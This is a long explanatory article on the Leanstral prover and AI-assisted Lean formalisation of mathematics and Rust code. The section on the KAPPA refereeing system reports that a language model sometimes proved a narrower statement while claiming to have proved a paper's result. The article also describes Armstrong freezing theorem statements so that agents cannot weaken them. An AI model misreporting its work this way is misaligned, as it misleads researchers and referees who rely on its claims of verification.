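### Competition problems and graduate algebra

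The perfect score on miniF2F is the least informative of these results, because a test that the best systems pass completely can no longer show which of them is better. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) describes competition benchmarks as essentially saturated.

FATE-H is closer to what a graduate student does. According to its documentation, its exercises in abstract and commutative algebra come from textbooks, final exams, PhD qualifying exams and the research literature. Leanstral proved 87 of the 100. A student preparing for an algebra exam could therefore expect it to prove most of the exercises, if someone had already stated them in Lean.

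FATE-X goes beyond both the qualifying exams and the mathematics in Mathlib, so a prover may have to develop some missing theory before it can start on a problem. Leanstral solved 34 of these problems, which Mistral AI called a new state of the art, but it led by only one problem. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Seed-Prover 1.5 at 33, AxProverBase at 24 and three older provers at zero in *Automated Theorem Proving on FATE-X*. DeepSeek V4 Flash has since passed Leanstral, solving 43 in tests by Moalla and colleagues. It's unclear whether any system has done better.

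The drop from 87 to 34 fits a wider pattern. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave frontier models 341 formalisation tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. The models received a proof in ordinary prose but had to build the missing definitions and lemmas themselves. Their success depended more on how well they could do this than on the branch of mathematics.

### Contributions to the Fermat project

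Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has a five-year grant of about £934,000, according to Justin Asher's *Formalize everything, now!* (2026). The project aims to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Contributors propose changes to the shared code through pull requests.

Mistral AI built FLTEval from these pull requests. For each one, the model must complete all the formal proofs and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. It works inside the project, where a proof may depend on definitions in several other files. Competition problems don't test this, because each is a single theorem that depends only on Mathlib.

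Mistral published costs for the March version of Leanstral and three Claude models. For version 1.5 it gave only the scores and said the cost was a seventh of Claude Opus 4.6's, so the last two costs in this table are estimates.

| Model | Attempts | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Presumably 1 | 23.0 | $184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Presumably 1 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Presumably 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
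| Leanstral, March | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral, March | 8 | 31.0 | $145 |
| Leanstral, March | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 | About $29 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | About $236 |

In July, Mistral reported that the March model scored 31.9 with eight attempts, but in March it had reported that score for sixteen attempts. The company may have repeated the test or copied the wrong row. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the improvement with eight attempts is either 11.3 or 12.2 points, depending on which figure is used.

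Version 1.5 also gains more from repeated attempts. Going from one attempt to eight adds 14.3 points, compared with 9.1 for the March model. If the estimates are right, though, each attempt costs about 60% more, perhaps because the new model works longer before stopping.

The comparison with Opus is less one-sided than "surpassing Opus 4.6's 39.6 at one-seventh the cost" suggests. Leanstral had eight attempts, while Opus apparently had one. With one attempt each, Opus completed over a third more tasks than Leanstral. Mistral also ran the models in its own program, Vibe, and Opus might have done better in another. Still, a user who wants to save money can reasonably give the cheaper model more attempts.

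Running several attempts works best when the task is to prove a fixed statement, because Lean then shows which attempt succeeded. If the task includes a new definition, eight attempts may produce eight definitions that all compile. A mathematician would have to read them and choose one, and Mistral's cost figures don't include that time.

Leanstral left 71% of the tasks unfinished with one attempt at each, and 57% with eight. A project leader who gives it ten typical contributions should therefore expect about three finished ones after one attempt at each, and about four after eight. The failed attempts may contain useful lemmas, but Mistral doesn't report partial progress. At these rates Leanstral can save a formalisation team a lot of work, but the team still needs people to do the rest.

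Other tests on real projects produced low scores too. Letson and colleagues collected gaps that Lean users had marked with `sorry` in 78 projects, and tested several provers on 1,000 of them. Gemini 3 Pro filled 11.0% with one attempt and 20.5% with 32. Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8% with one attempt, slightly less than the 8.4% filled by trying a list of Lean's ordinary tactics without any language model. Some of the gaps were open research problems, so we shouldn't expect any prover to fill them all. These models date from around the start of 2026, and the test didn't include Leanstral. Letson and colleagues found that feedback from failed attempts improved results most, which favours Leanstral because Mistral trained it to read Lean's error messages.

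Opus 4.6 is also a dated comparison. By October 2026 mathematicians were using Opus 5.5, and neither of Mistral's posts includes a score for it. Anthropic had also gone far beyond the individual contributions in FLTEval. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude proved the whole theorem in about eleven days, starting on August 7, five weeks after Mistral's announcement. Many agents worked in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they decided what to prove next using a program called Prove2Me, which mapped how the intermediate theorems depended on one another. That run can't be converted into an FLTEval score, but it suggests that 39.6 is a poor estimate of what Anthropic's current models could achieve.

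Leanstral can also help with maintenance, where the difficulty is in the software rather than the mathematics. Mistral gave the March version a question from a Stack Exchange site about a script that had stopped compiling in a new release of Lean. The script's author had used the keyword `def` to give lists of true-or-false values a shorter name, `T2`. The tactic `rw`, which replaces one expression with an equal one, could no longer treat `T2` as a list. Leanstral, which had not trained on that release, reproduced the error and suggested the keyword `abbrev`, which lets Lean treat the name and its definition as the same. A repair like this may be more useful than a new theorem to a mathematician whose old proofs break after an update.

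### Checking one's own papers

Mathematicians have written in detail about formalising their own research with AI, but mostly with larger models than Leanstral. Mitchell Taylor (2026) did so in *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Buzzard's Xena blog. Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and reports probably being the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of teaching were enough to learn to check whether a Lean statement matched the theorem in a paper.

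In February 2026 the course's teacher, Jaume de Dios Pont, suggested that language models could now do the rest. Within a month, Taylor and de Dios Pont had two of their joint papers in Lean. By November more than a dozen members of their research community had papers verified. One colleague, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of it with AI.

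Taylor considers it useful to check proofs while a paper is still in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in any one can ruin the whole paper. If Lean has accepted the earlier parts, the author can take more risks with the later ones. This benefit differs from certifying a finished theorem and depends on proofs being cheap, because the author may have to throw some away.

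In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer basic prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib. They advise authors to focus on learning to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the faulty version.

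Scott Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports even faster work. Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, worked with collaborators to formalise seven theorems or papers in two or three weeks. A 145-page paper of Armstrong's own took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean, and a well-known theorem about the Navier-Stokes equations took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

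In Armstrong's setup, Claude Opus 5.5 plans the project and directs up to 12 other agents. It first has the most important statements written in Lean and "frozen", so no agent can change a theorem to make it easier to prove. A very cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest.

Armstrong has several subscriptions and recommends a $200 one from Anthropic or OpenAI, ideally both. With five at $200 a month, the seven formalisations would have cost about $140 each, plus the cost of a server with many processors. That's far more than $4, but it pays for formalising a complete paper, including the definitions and hundreds of lemmas.

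These are reports by enthusiasts about projects that worked. Armstrong's readers have doubted that it is so easy, and Taylor limits the claim to mathematicians with access to a frontier model. But the researchers were formalising their own results, so they were well placed to notice if the Lean statements were wrong.

### Free access or a better model

No research mathematician is widely known to have published a comparable account of Leanstral. Many people may have used it to prove a lemma or repair a proof and not thought it worth a blog post. It was also free to use for only three months, and much stronger models became available in that time. Still, without a prominent success, it is hard to argue that Mistral's offer changed how mathematicians work.

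The new tools for checking papers also depend on paid services. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a program that helps authors find gaps in their own papers. The program runs inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. On the public evidence, then, paid access to large models has done more to spread formalisation among researchers than free access to a small model.

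Other free resources helped a great deal, though. Lean and Mathlib cost nothing, Armstrong has published the instructions that guide the agents, and David Muñoz-Lahoz wrote tutorials for people with no computing experience. Taylor's group also had a teacher. A mathematician who has never seen Lean would probably gain more from ten hours of teaching than from free tokens.

Price still keeps people out, since a student or a mathematician at a poorly funded university may not be able to spend $200 a month. Armstrong's division of labour suggests how a small model could help. If a cheap model can write most of the Lean while a better one plans and repairs, a department could run Leanstral for the routine lemmas and pay for a frontier model only when Leanstral gets stuck. Nobody is known to have tried this with Leanstral on a whole paper.

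### Do mathematicians need more proofs?

In September, Asher called for a formal library of all known mathematics and backed Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal to build one. Anyone could then search the literature by computer and check any part of it. The strongest reason to want this is trust. As the Simons Foundation explains, no researcher can personally verify every result their work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on familiar authors and trusted journals. A Lean proof gives newcomers another way to be believed. Strangers can also collaborate more safely, since Lean checks each person's contribution.

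Refereeing could also become faster. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates a statistics paper into Lean, following the paper's own argument step by step. Bastounis and colleagues consider this kind of faithful translation much harder than finding any valid Lean proof of a given statement. The system reports whether each result is verified, verified only under stated assumptions, faulty or unfinished. Wang tested it on three published papers, using the versions from before their public corrections. In all three it found the known error at the right step, along with other problems that Wang confirmed by hand.

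Three papers are too few to show how often KAPPA would miss an error, but Wang's comparison shows a risk of working without such a system. When the same language model worked on the papers directly with Lean, it sometimes proved a narrower statement and reported that it had proved the paper's own result. A journal would need a tool that prevents this before it could excuse referees from checking proofs.

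Many experts in formalisation nevertheless object to producing Lean code as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Its main example is the project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February, while the project was still under way, the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof with AI. The original team tried to clean up the code, found that this was more trouble than it was worth, and went back to writing its own version, with plenty of help from AI.

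They also expect little lasting value from Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. Buzzard is continuing with a more modern proof. In a statement a commenter copied to Hacker News (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic went much further than the grant required, but points out that the grant also includes contributing to Lean's shared code.

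Formalising by hand is valuable partly because it is difficult. In *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), Seewoo Lee, a postdoc at EPFL in Switzerland, gives an example from the same sphere-packing project. One step of Viazovska's argument relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalise, so the team looked for another way and found a more direct proof. A team with an unlimited supply of proofs might have formalised the technical results without looking for an alternative. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) ends by urging mathematicians to learn Lean themselves, and describes careful formalisation as "illuminating the process".

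Formal proofs that are easy to produce can also lead to new mathematics. Lee describes a theorem about sets in certain vector spaces that includes the bound 2K¹² (smaller is better). After Terence Tao and others had formalised it, a mathematician named Liao found that changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 reduced the bound to 2K¹¹, which is ten times smaller when K is 10. With a formal proof, a mathematician can change the constant and see in Lean which steps fail. A model like Leanstral could then try to repair those steps, so the mathematician could test many variations in an afternoon.

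AI can also search for proofs of unsettled statements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Mathematicians were already interested in Erdős's problems, but computers can generate almost unlimited new conjectures about sequences. As proofs of such statements get cheaper, deciding which ones are interesting becomes a larger share of the work.

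### 722 papers at once

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 tested these arguments. In the Xena post, Buzzard estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code, and later gives the number as 290, or 40%. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the main theorem, which leaves about 250 papers, or roughly a third of the release. For the other two-thirds, readers have to judge the main result from the prose.

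OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Lean catches this sort of error, so the retractions support the case for formalising more. But they don't show how much safer the papers with code are. Three retractions among some 430 papers is a rate of 0.7%, and at that rate we would expect only two among the 290 with code. The three retractions may also stem from a single shared mistake.

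The release is better evidence that reading has become the bottleneck. A mathematician who read one paper per working day would need about three years to read it all, and many of the papers would take much longer than a day. Avigad and colleagues call the results "astonishing and important" but find most of the prose impenetrable. They also worry that OpenAI's emphasis on correctness discourages the explanation that lets others build on a result.

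Posting the papers one by one would have been slow too. On October 1 the preprint server arXiv, where many mathematicians publish their work before it reaches a journal, limited each submitter to two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit all 722.

The server covers physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics, so the cap isn't aimed at Lean proofs in particular. A Lean certificate would also do little to help a moderator decide whether a paper is worth posting, because a correct result can still be thin. If the cap reflects how little time moderators have, it is a sign that people's attention is scarce, but weak evidence against formalisation.

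AI may ease the reading problem as well as cause it. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on someone's complaint that even experts found most of the papers in OpenAI's release hard to read. The person complaining added that someone had got Claude to write a clearer version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. OpenAI could presumably have done the same before publishing. But a clearer paper still takes time to absorb, and someone has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the argument.

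PaperFormalizer leaves more of this work to authors. It pauses for clarification when a statement is ambiguous, and the author can reject any repair it proposes. It produces a revised paper in which each formal statement links to the original. This takes more of the author's time than an unattended overnight run, but later readers don't have to guess what the author meant.

The critics' objections are most convincing for famous theorems that experts already believe, and less so when a mathematician checks a new paper before sending it to a journal, as Taylor does. The new result may still be wrong, and the author already understands the argument and cares about the answer. Even if nobody reuses the Lean code, it is useful if it exposes a mistake or lets the author move on to the next part of the paper. Avigad and colleagues themselves accept that the Lean proof mattered for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes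 result, because the written proof was so hard to follow.

For known mathematics, they want a well-organised library that people and AI systems can both use in new research. Progress depends on contributions that fit the existing definitions and that a maintainer will accept, so the number of finished proofs is a poor measure of it. FLTEval comes closer than Mistral's other benchmarks to testing for such contributions, although a passing score doesn't guarantee that a maintainer would want the code.

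## What cheap proofs offer software engineers

Mathematicians usually start with a statement to prove, while software engineers more often have a program that seems to work but no exact description of what it should do. Before Leanstral 1.5 can prove anything about such a program, someone has to translate the code into Lean and decide which properties it should have. For its July announcement, Mistral built a pipeline that did both automatically. Mistral ran it on open-source projects written in Rust, a language popular for software that has to be fast and secure.

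### How the bug search works

Mistral AI describes four steps:

1. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral infers from the code what the programmer intended, and writes properties that the code should therefore have.
3. Leanstral tries to prove each property, with four attempts.
4. If all four fail, it tries to prove the opposite, again with four attempts.

The first step is harder than it sounds because a Rust function can change data in memory, while a Lean function only takes inputs and returns an output. If a Rust function changes a list, Aeneas produces a Lean function that takes the old list and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is safe because Rust's ownership rules guarantee that no other part of the program can access the list while the function is using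 it.

The translated function also returns a label with its result. The label is `ok` if the Rust program would return normally, `fail` if it would crash, and `div` if it would run forever. For example, Rust's ordinary unsigned integers can't be negative, so 5 − 2 gives `ok 3` and 2 − 5 gives `fail`. This lets Leanstral prove theorems about crashes.

A proof that a function never fails has to cover every possible input, but a disproof needs only one input that makes the function fail. The fourth step is essential because four failed attempts at a proof may just mean that the property is hard to prove. If the attempts at a disproof fail too, the property stays undecided. Mistral hasn't published how many properties Leanstral proved or how many stayed undecided.

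Aeneas can't translate all Rust code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using it for cryptographic software at the company Runtime Verification. Aeneas didn't handle `unsafe` code, in which programmers switch off some of the compiler's protections, and it couldn't follow calls into outside libraries. When production code was too complicated, the team wrote a simpler version of its mathematical core and verified that. Such a proof applies to the original only if the two versions do the same thing. Mistral counted 57 repositories, but it's unclear how much of each Aeneas could translate.

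### 47 flags and 11 bugs

The search flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven of them (about 23%) pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. The other 36 were false alarms of some kind.

Mistral doesn't explain the 36. Leanstral more likely guessed wrong about what the programmer intended than produced faulty proofs, because Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof.

The easiest mistake is to leave out an assumption. Klaus and colleagues worked on a function in the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3 that subtracts a final height from a current height. The subtraction fails if the final height is larger, so one of their theorems assumes that the final height is smaller. A model given only this function might leave out the assumption and prove, correctly, that the function can fail. The engineer would then have to find out whether the rest of the program could ever supply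 a larger final height.

Some overflows are also deliberate. For example, programs that compute checksums often let a number run past its maximum and start again from zero. *Detect Go’s silent arithmetic bugs with go-panikint* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that makes programs in the language Go crash when a number overflows. The company had to add a way for programmers to mark harmless cases. Leanstral would have to recognise such cases from the code.

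Engineers have to spend time investigating false alarms. If each flag took an hour to investigate, the whole list would take 47 hours, or a little over four hours per genuine bug and more than nine per new one. That might be worthwhile for a bug in a payment system but not for one in a hobby project. Checking a flag is faster when the disproof contains a specific input, because the engineer can run the program on it.

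The search found 11 bugs in 57 repositories, or about one for every five repositories, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### The varinteger bug

Mistral describes only one of the bugs, in a Rust library called varinteger. The library stores integers in a variable number of bytes, so small numbers take less space. Its public page, datrs' *varinteger*, shows how to store the number 1,000.

Negative numbers need special treatment, because computers normally represent −1 as a row of 64 ones. Stored directly in this format, it would take ten bytes, according to the documentation of a similar library on Docs.rs. Zigzag encoding avoids this by alternating between negative and positive numbers:

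| Original number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rule, as dominictarr, in *signed-varint*, gives it for a JavaScript package, is that a positive number x becomes 2x and a negative number x becomes −2x − 1. To decode a stored value n, a program reverses this:

```
n even:  n / 2
n odd:   −(n + 1) / 2
```

The stored value 3, for example, decodes to −(3 + 1)/2, which is −2.

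The problem occurs at the largest value that fits in 64 bits, 2⁶⁴ − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Because this value is odd, the program uses the second formula, which first adds 1. The sum is 2⁶⁴, which needs a 65th bit.

| | Result for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 |
|---|---|
| Right answer | −2⁶³, or −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 |
| Rust in debug mode | The program crashes |
| Rust in release mode | 0 |

Programmers use debug mode while writing a program and release mode for the version they distribute. In release mode, Rust by default drops the extra bit, so the sum becomes 0 and half of it is still 0. The most negative 64-bit number therefore comes back as zero without any warning. The library's documentation on Docs.rs confirms the right answer with a check that this number encodes to 2⁶⁴ − 1.

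A small change to the formula for odd values avoids the overflow:

```
n odd:   −((n − 1) / 2) − 1
```

For n = 3 this gives −1 − 1, which is still −2. For the largest value, (n − 1)/2 is 2⁶³ − 1. Its negative is −2⁶³ + 1, and subtracting 1 gives −2⁶³. Every intermediate result now fits in 64 bits. Mistral quotes the faulty expression from the library's `sign` function as `(value + 1)`, so the same change should work there.

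The bug is real but minor. According to its entry in the Lib.rs catalogue, the *varinteger* library is 94 lines long, was last released in July 2018, and is downloaded about 2,000 times a month. Few programs need to store −9 quintillion, though an attacker could send the encoded value deliberately.

### Would a test have found it?

Mistral says testing and fuzzing "would typically miss" this case. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves.

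The claim would be right about purely random inputs. The chance of picking 2⁶⁴ − 1 is one in 18 quintillion, so at a billion tries a second, finding it would take 585 years on average. The claim is also right about a programmer who tests only a few ordinary numbers such as 1,000.

But careful programmers test extreme values because these often cause overflows. Docs.rs' *pack-io 0.9.0*, the source code of another Rust library with zigzag encoding, includes a test that encodes and decodes nine numbers, including the smallest and largest that fit in 64 bits. varinteger decodes the smallest as zero. Fuzzers commonly try such values too, and Trail of Bits used fuzzing to find a similar overflow in the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains. If two numbers in a query added up to more than 64 bits allow, the query returned an empty list.

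Klaus and colleagues point out that fuzzing detects only visible failures such as crashes. A release build of varinteger returns 0, so a fuzzer might miss the bug, but a debug build would crash. Programmers can also keep the overflow checks in release builds by changing one setting, as tialaramex (2021) explains in a reader's comment on *The Sequoia seq_file vulnerability*, on the news site LWN.

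So Mistral chose a poor example to show the limits of testing. A bug that appears only when several ordinary-looking values coincide would have been more persuasive, because testing extreme inputs would not expose it. Proof has a clearer advantage once the programmer has fixed the bug in Mistral's example. Leanstral could then try to prove that the new formula is right for all 18 quintillion inputs, which are too many to test one by one.

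### How long an AVL tree takes

Mistral's other case study is about speed. A search tree puts smaller items to the left of each branching point and larger ones to the right, so a program can find an item without looking through them all. If the items arrive in sorted order, a simple tree grows into one long chain, and finding the last of a million items takes a million comparisons. An AVL tree prevents this by rearranging itself whenever the two sides of a branching point differ in height by more than one level.

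Leanstral proved that adding or deleting an item in an existing tree implementation takes O(log n) time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of items in the tree.

The implementation counts steps with a Lean construct called TimeM, which attaches a running total to each result. When one operation follows another, their totals add up. Leanstral had to track both these totals and what the program did to the tree.

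The proof for adding an item has two parts:

```
steps  ≤  48 × height + a constant
height ≤  a constant × log n
```

For the first, Leanstral used structural induction. It showed that if the bound holds for the smaller trees on either side of a branching point, it also holds for the whole tree, treating each kind of rearrangement as a separate case. Mistral calls the bound "almost tight", meaning that a number much smaller than 48 wouldn't work.

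The second part depends on the tree staying balanced. An AVL tree's height is at most about 1.44 times the base-2 logarithm of n, a standard textbook result. A tree with a million items therefore has at most 28 levels, and adding another item takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps plus the constant. Doubling the number of items adds only about 69 steps to the limit.

The whole task took 2.7 million tokens and 22 context compactions. At Mistral Small 4's price for output tokens, that is about $1.60, plus the cost of the text the model reread. Few programmers would have spent days proving by hand that their version of a well-known data structure matches its textbook speed, but some might pay about that much to check it.

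The result is about counted steps rather than milliseconds, so it doesn't include delays such as waiting for data from memory. It also depends on the programmer counting the right operations. If the code left out the comparisons, Leanstral could prove a bound that is too low, and Lean would accept it.

### Someone still has to write the specification

The missing comparisons illustrate the main objection to verifying software with AI. A proof is only as useful as its specification, which someone still has to write and read. In its March post, Mistral AI said it wanted people to dictate what they want instead of debugging code. But a precise description can be as easy to get wrong as a program.

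Valim (2026), in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, uses sorting to show how much a specification has to include. José Valim, who created the programming language Elixir, lists three properties of a function that sorts a list:

- The output is in order.
- The output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.
- Sorting the output again changes nothing.

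Two useless functions show which of these properties matter:

| Function | In order | Same items | No change when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns the input unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who forgot the second property could get a valid proof for a function that throws away all the data. The third property follows from the first two and doesn't exclude either of the useless functions, though it sounds reassuring.

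A specification can also be correct but leave out part of the program. The blog post *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a ZIP program with formally verified compression and decompression. A 156-byte ZIP file could crash it if the stated size of the file's contents was several exabytes, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The proofs didn't cover the part of the program that reads the stated size. The standard unzip program has no such proofs, but it compares the stated size with the size of the ZIP file and doesn't crash.

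Reading a specification doesn't always save time either. One problem Serbanuta and colleagues worked on was to write a function that reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the result is too large. The specification defines the reversal a second time, using numbers of unlimited size, and is about as long as the function. An engineer who can check the specification could probably check the code. Relying on a specification makes much more sense for a program like seL4, which took months to specify and 20 person-years to prove correct.

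### Can a model draft it?

A model can write the specification too, as Leanstral did in the bug search, leaving a person only to approve it. The best public figures on this come from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark by Zichen Xie and colleagues with about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust. Each problem has a description in English, a specification approved by experts, a working program and a proof. The proofs use Verus, a tool that checks Rust code with an automatic solver.

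Xie and colleagues tested ten models in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with these results when it had one attempt per problem:

| Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92% |
| Write the specification | 48% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 14% |
| All three, from the description alone | 5% |

Proof was the hardest task in the spring, but it is the one where a model can most easily correct itself. Lean or Verus rejects a bad proof and reports the error, so the model can try again until it succeeds. No such program can detect when a model has misunderstood what the customer wanted.

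Tests can catch some incorrect specifications. VeriContest checks that each specification accepts examples of correct answers and rejects altered ones. A sorting specification that only required the output to be in order would fail as soon as it accepted an empty list as the answer for [3, 1, 2]. This works well for competition problems, which come with many examples. For a new program, an engineer would have to supply the examples, though that is easier than writing a specification in Lean.

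If a model infers the specification from the code, as Mistral had Leanstral do, it may mistake a bug for intended behaviour and prove that the code meets a wrong specification. In varinteger, for example, a model could have concluded that 2⁶⁴ − 1 should decode to 0. Leanstral avoided this mistake, but any bugs missed this way elsewhere in the search would go unreported. Documentation, function names and bug reports are safer evidence of intent than the code.

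Counterexamples can also help people check a model's draft. With yamafaktory's *Formal*, a free tool for Lean, an AI agent writes both the properties and the proofs, and the tool searches for an input that makes each property false. For the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, it returns [0, 1], which reverses to [1, 0]. A programmer who can't read the formal statement can still understand that example. The tool can't find a counterexample to a property that is true but too weak, so a person still has to ask what is missing.

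### 1,325 proofs at about a dollar each

By October, proof was no longer the hard part of VeriContest. Serbanuta and colleagues gave the benchmark's programs and specifications to Rust-Prover, which translates them into Lean using modified versions of Aeneas and a companion tool. This turned the 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems. A fixed series of Lean tactics was tried on each theorem first, and agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did the rest.

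They proved all 1,325. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. The run took about 35 hours with three agents working at once and cost $1,792 in total. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, though the agents could test drafts in Lean without limit before that.

This is a big change from May, when Klaus and colleagues reported that people still had to find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. A proof about a loop usually depends on finding the right one. In the digit-reversing problem, Opus 5.5 found the invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes, with some 150 lines of Lean. The invariant was essentially the one in the benchmark's own proof, which the agent hadn't been given.

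Lean itself probably explains only part of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. A newer model and the chance to retry therefore explain much of the improvement over GPT-5.5's 14%. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so they may also have been in Opus 5.5's training data, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

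Cheaper models did well too. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over the ones Luna couldn't prove. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the remaining 179, for a recorded total of $643, or 48 cents per proof. The true cost was somewhat higher because some sessions left no record. In a test with ten theorems, GPT-6.1 Sol proved them all for about 40 cents each. Leanstral wasn't one of the nine models in that test, so nobody knows whether it could match these prices.

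Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers and has used Rust-Prover since June on software for the Solana blockchain. They have a commercial interest in showing that the product works. This interest hardly affects the proofs, since Lean's kernel checked each one twice, but it matters more for the steps that Lean doesn't check.

One of these was restating the benchmark's specifications in a form Rust-Prover could use. A program did this for 768 problems, and AI agents did it for the other 239. The company could validate 658 of the specifications by running them on the benchmark's tests. For nearly all of the rest, it relied on an agent's reviews, which found no errors, though some covered only samples.

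The company also had to show that the Lean programs behaved like the Rust originals. It checked this carefully, but with tests and reviews rather than proofs. It ran 105 of the Lean programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results matched every time. For 27 problems, it had to alter the program or the specification to make the translation work, for example by replacing text with lists of bytes.

The bigger limitation, which Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge, is that they don't yet know how far the result applies to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. Competition programs are also short and self-contained, and their descriptions are mostly unambiguous. A customer's program may depend on outside libraries, and its owners may disagree about what it should do.

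The study shows that a current model can prove a small program correct for about the price of a cup of coffee, once someone has specified what "correct" means. At that price, an engineer might prove dozens of properties about one important function. An hour of an engineer's time costs far more than a dollar, so writing and reviewing those properties would probably be most of the cost.

### Who uses it in production

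No company is publicly known to use Leanstral to verify software that it sells or runs. Mistral AI's download page describes the model as suitable for "properties of Rust fragments" but names no users. The clearest outside use is in research, where *Magenta* (2026) includes a prompt telling Leanstral to translate another model's solution to a mathematics problem into Lean without fixing its mistakes.

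Companies use Lean itself in production. A June slide deck from Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a verified program that generates the random noise needed for differential privacy, a way to publish statistics without revealing information about individuals. Amazon uses SampCert in a service for analysing shared data. SampCert's correctness depends on more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. It also shows that verified software doesn't have to be slow, since it generates one type of noise more than twice as fast as a common alternative.

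The same slides describe work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Developers are rewriting it in Rust and using Aeneas to translate the code into Lean. Aeneas has also helped verify part of Lean. De Moura explains that Breitner used it to prove that the Rust version of the new con-leche kernel follows the same checking algorithm as the original.

These projects have specialists who can judge a specification, and they protect code where one mistake could affect millions of people. Lean's creator expects the need for verification to spread as AI writes more software. The importance of specifications is a main subject of *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, his interview with Lorica (2026).

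Smaller teams have started too. Valim's tool, Lynx, removes one obstacle for programmers who don't know Lean. They can write and review the desired properties in Elixir or the related language Erlang, and Lynx translates them into Lean. Valim has used it to prove that Erlang's standard code for the data format JSON can write data and read it back unchanged.

Companies are probably most likely to adopt Leanstral for confidential code. The free endpoint's data terms made it unsuitable for that, but a company can run the downloaded weights on its own servers. Klaus and colleagues plan to have AI provers attempt every new `sorry` automatically before a human reviewer looks at the code. A company could run Leanstral this way overnight without sending any code outside, then use a stronger model for any proofs still missing in the morning.
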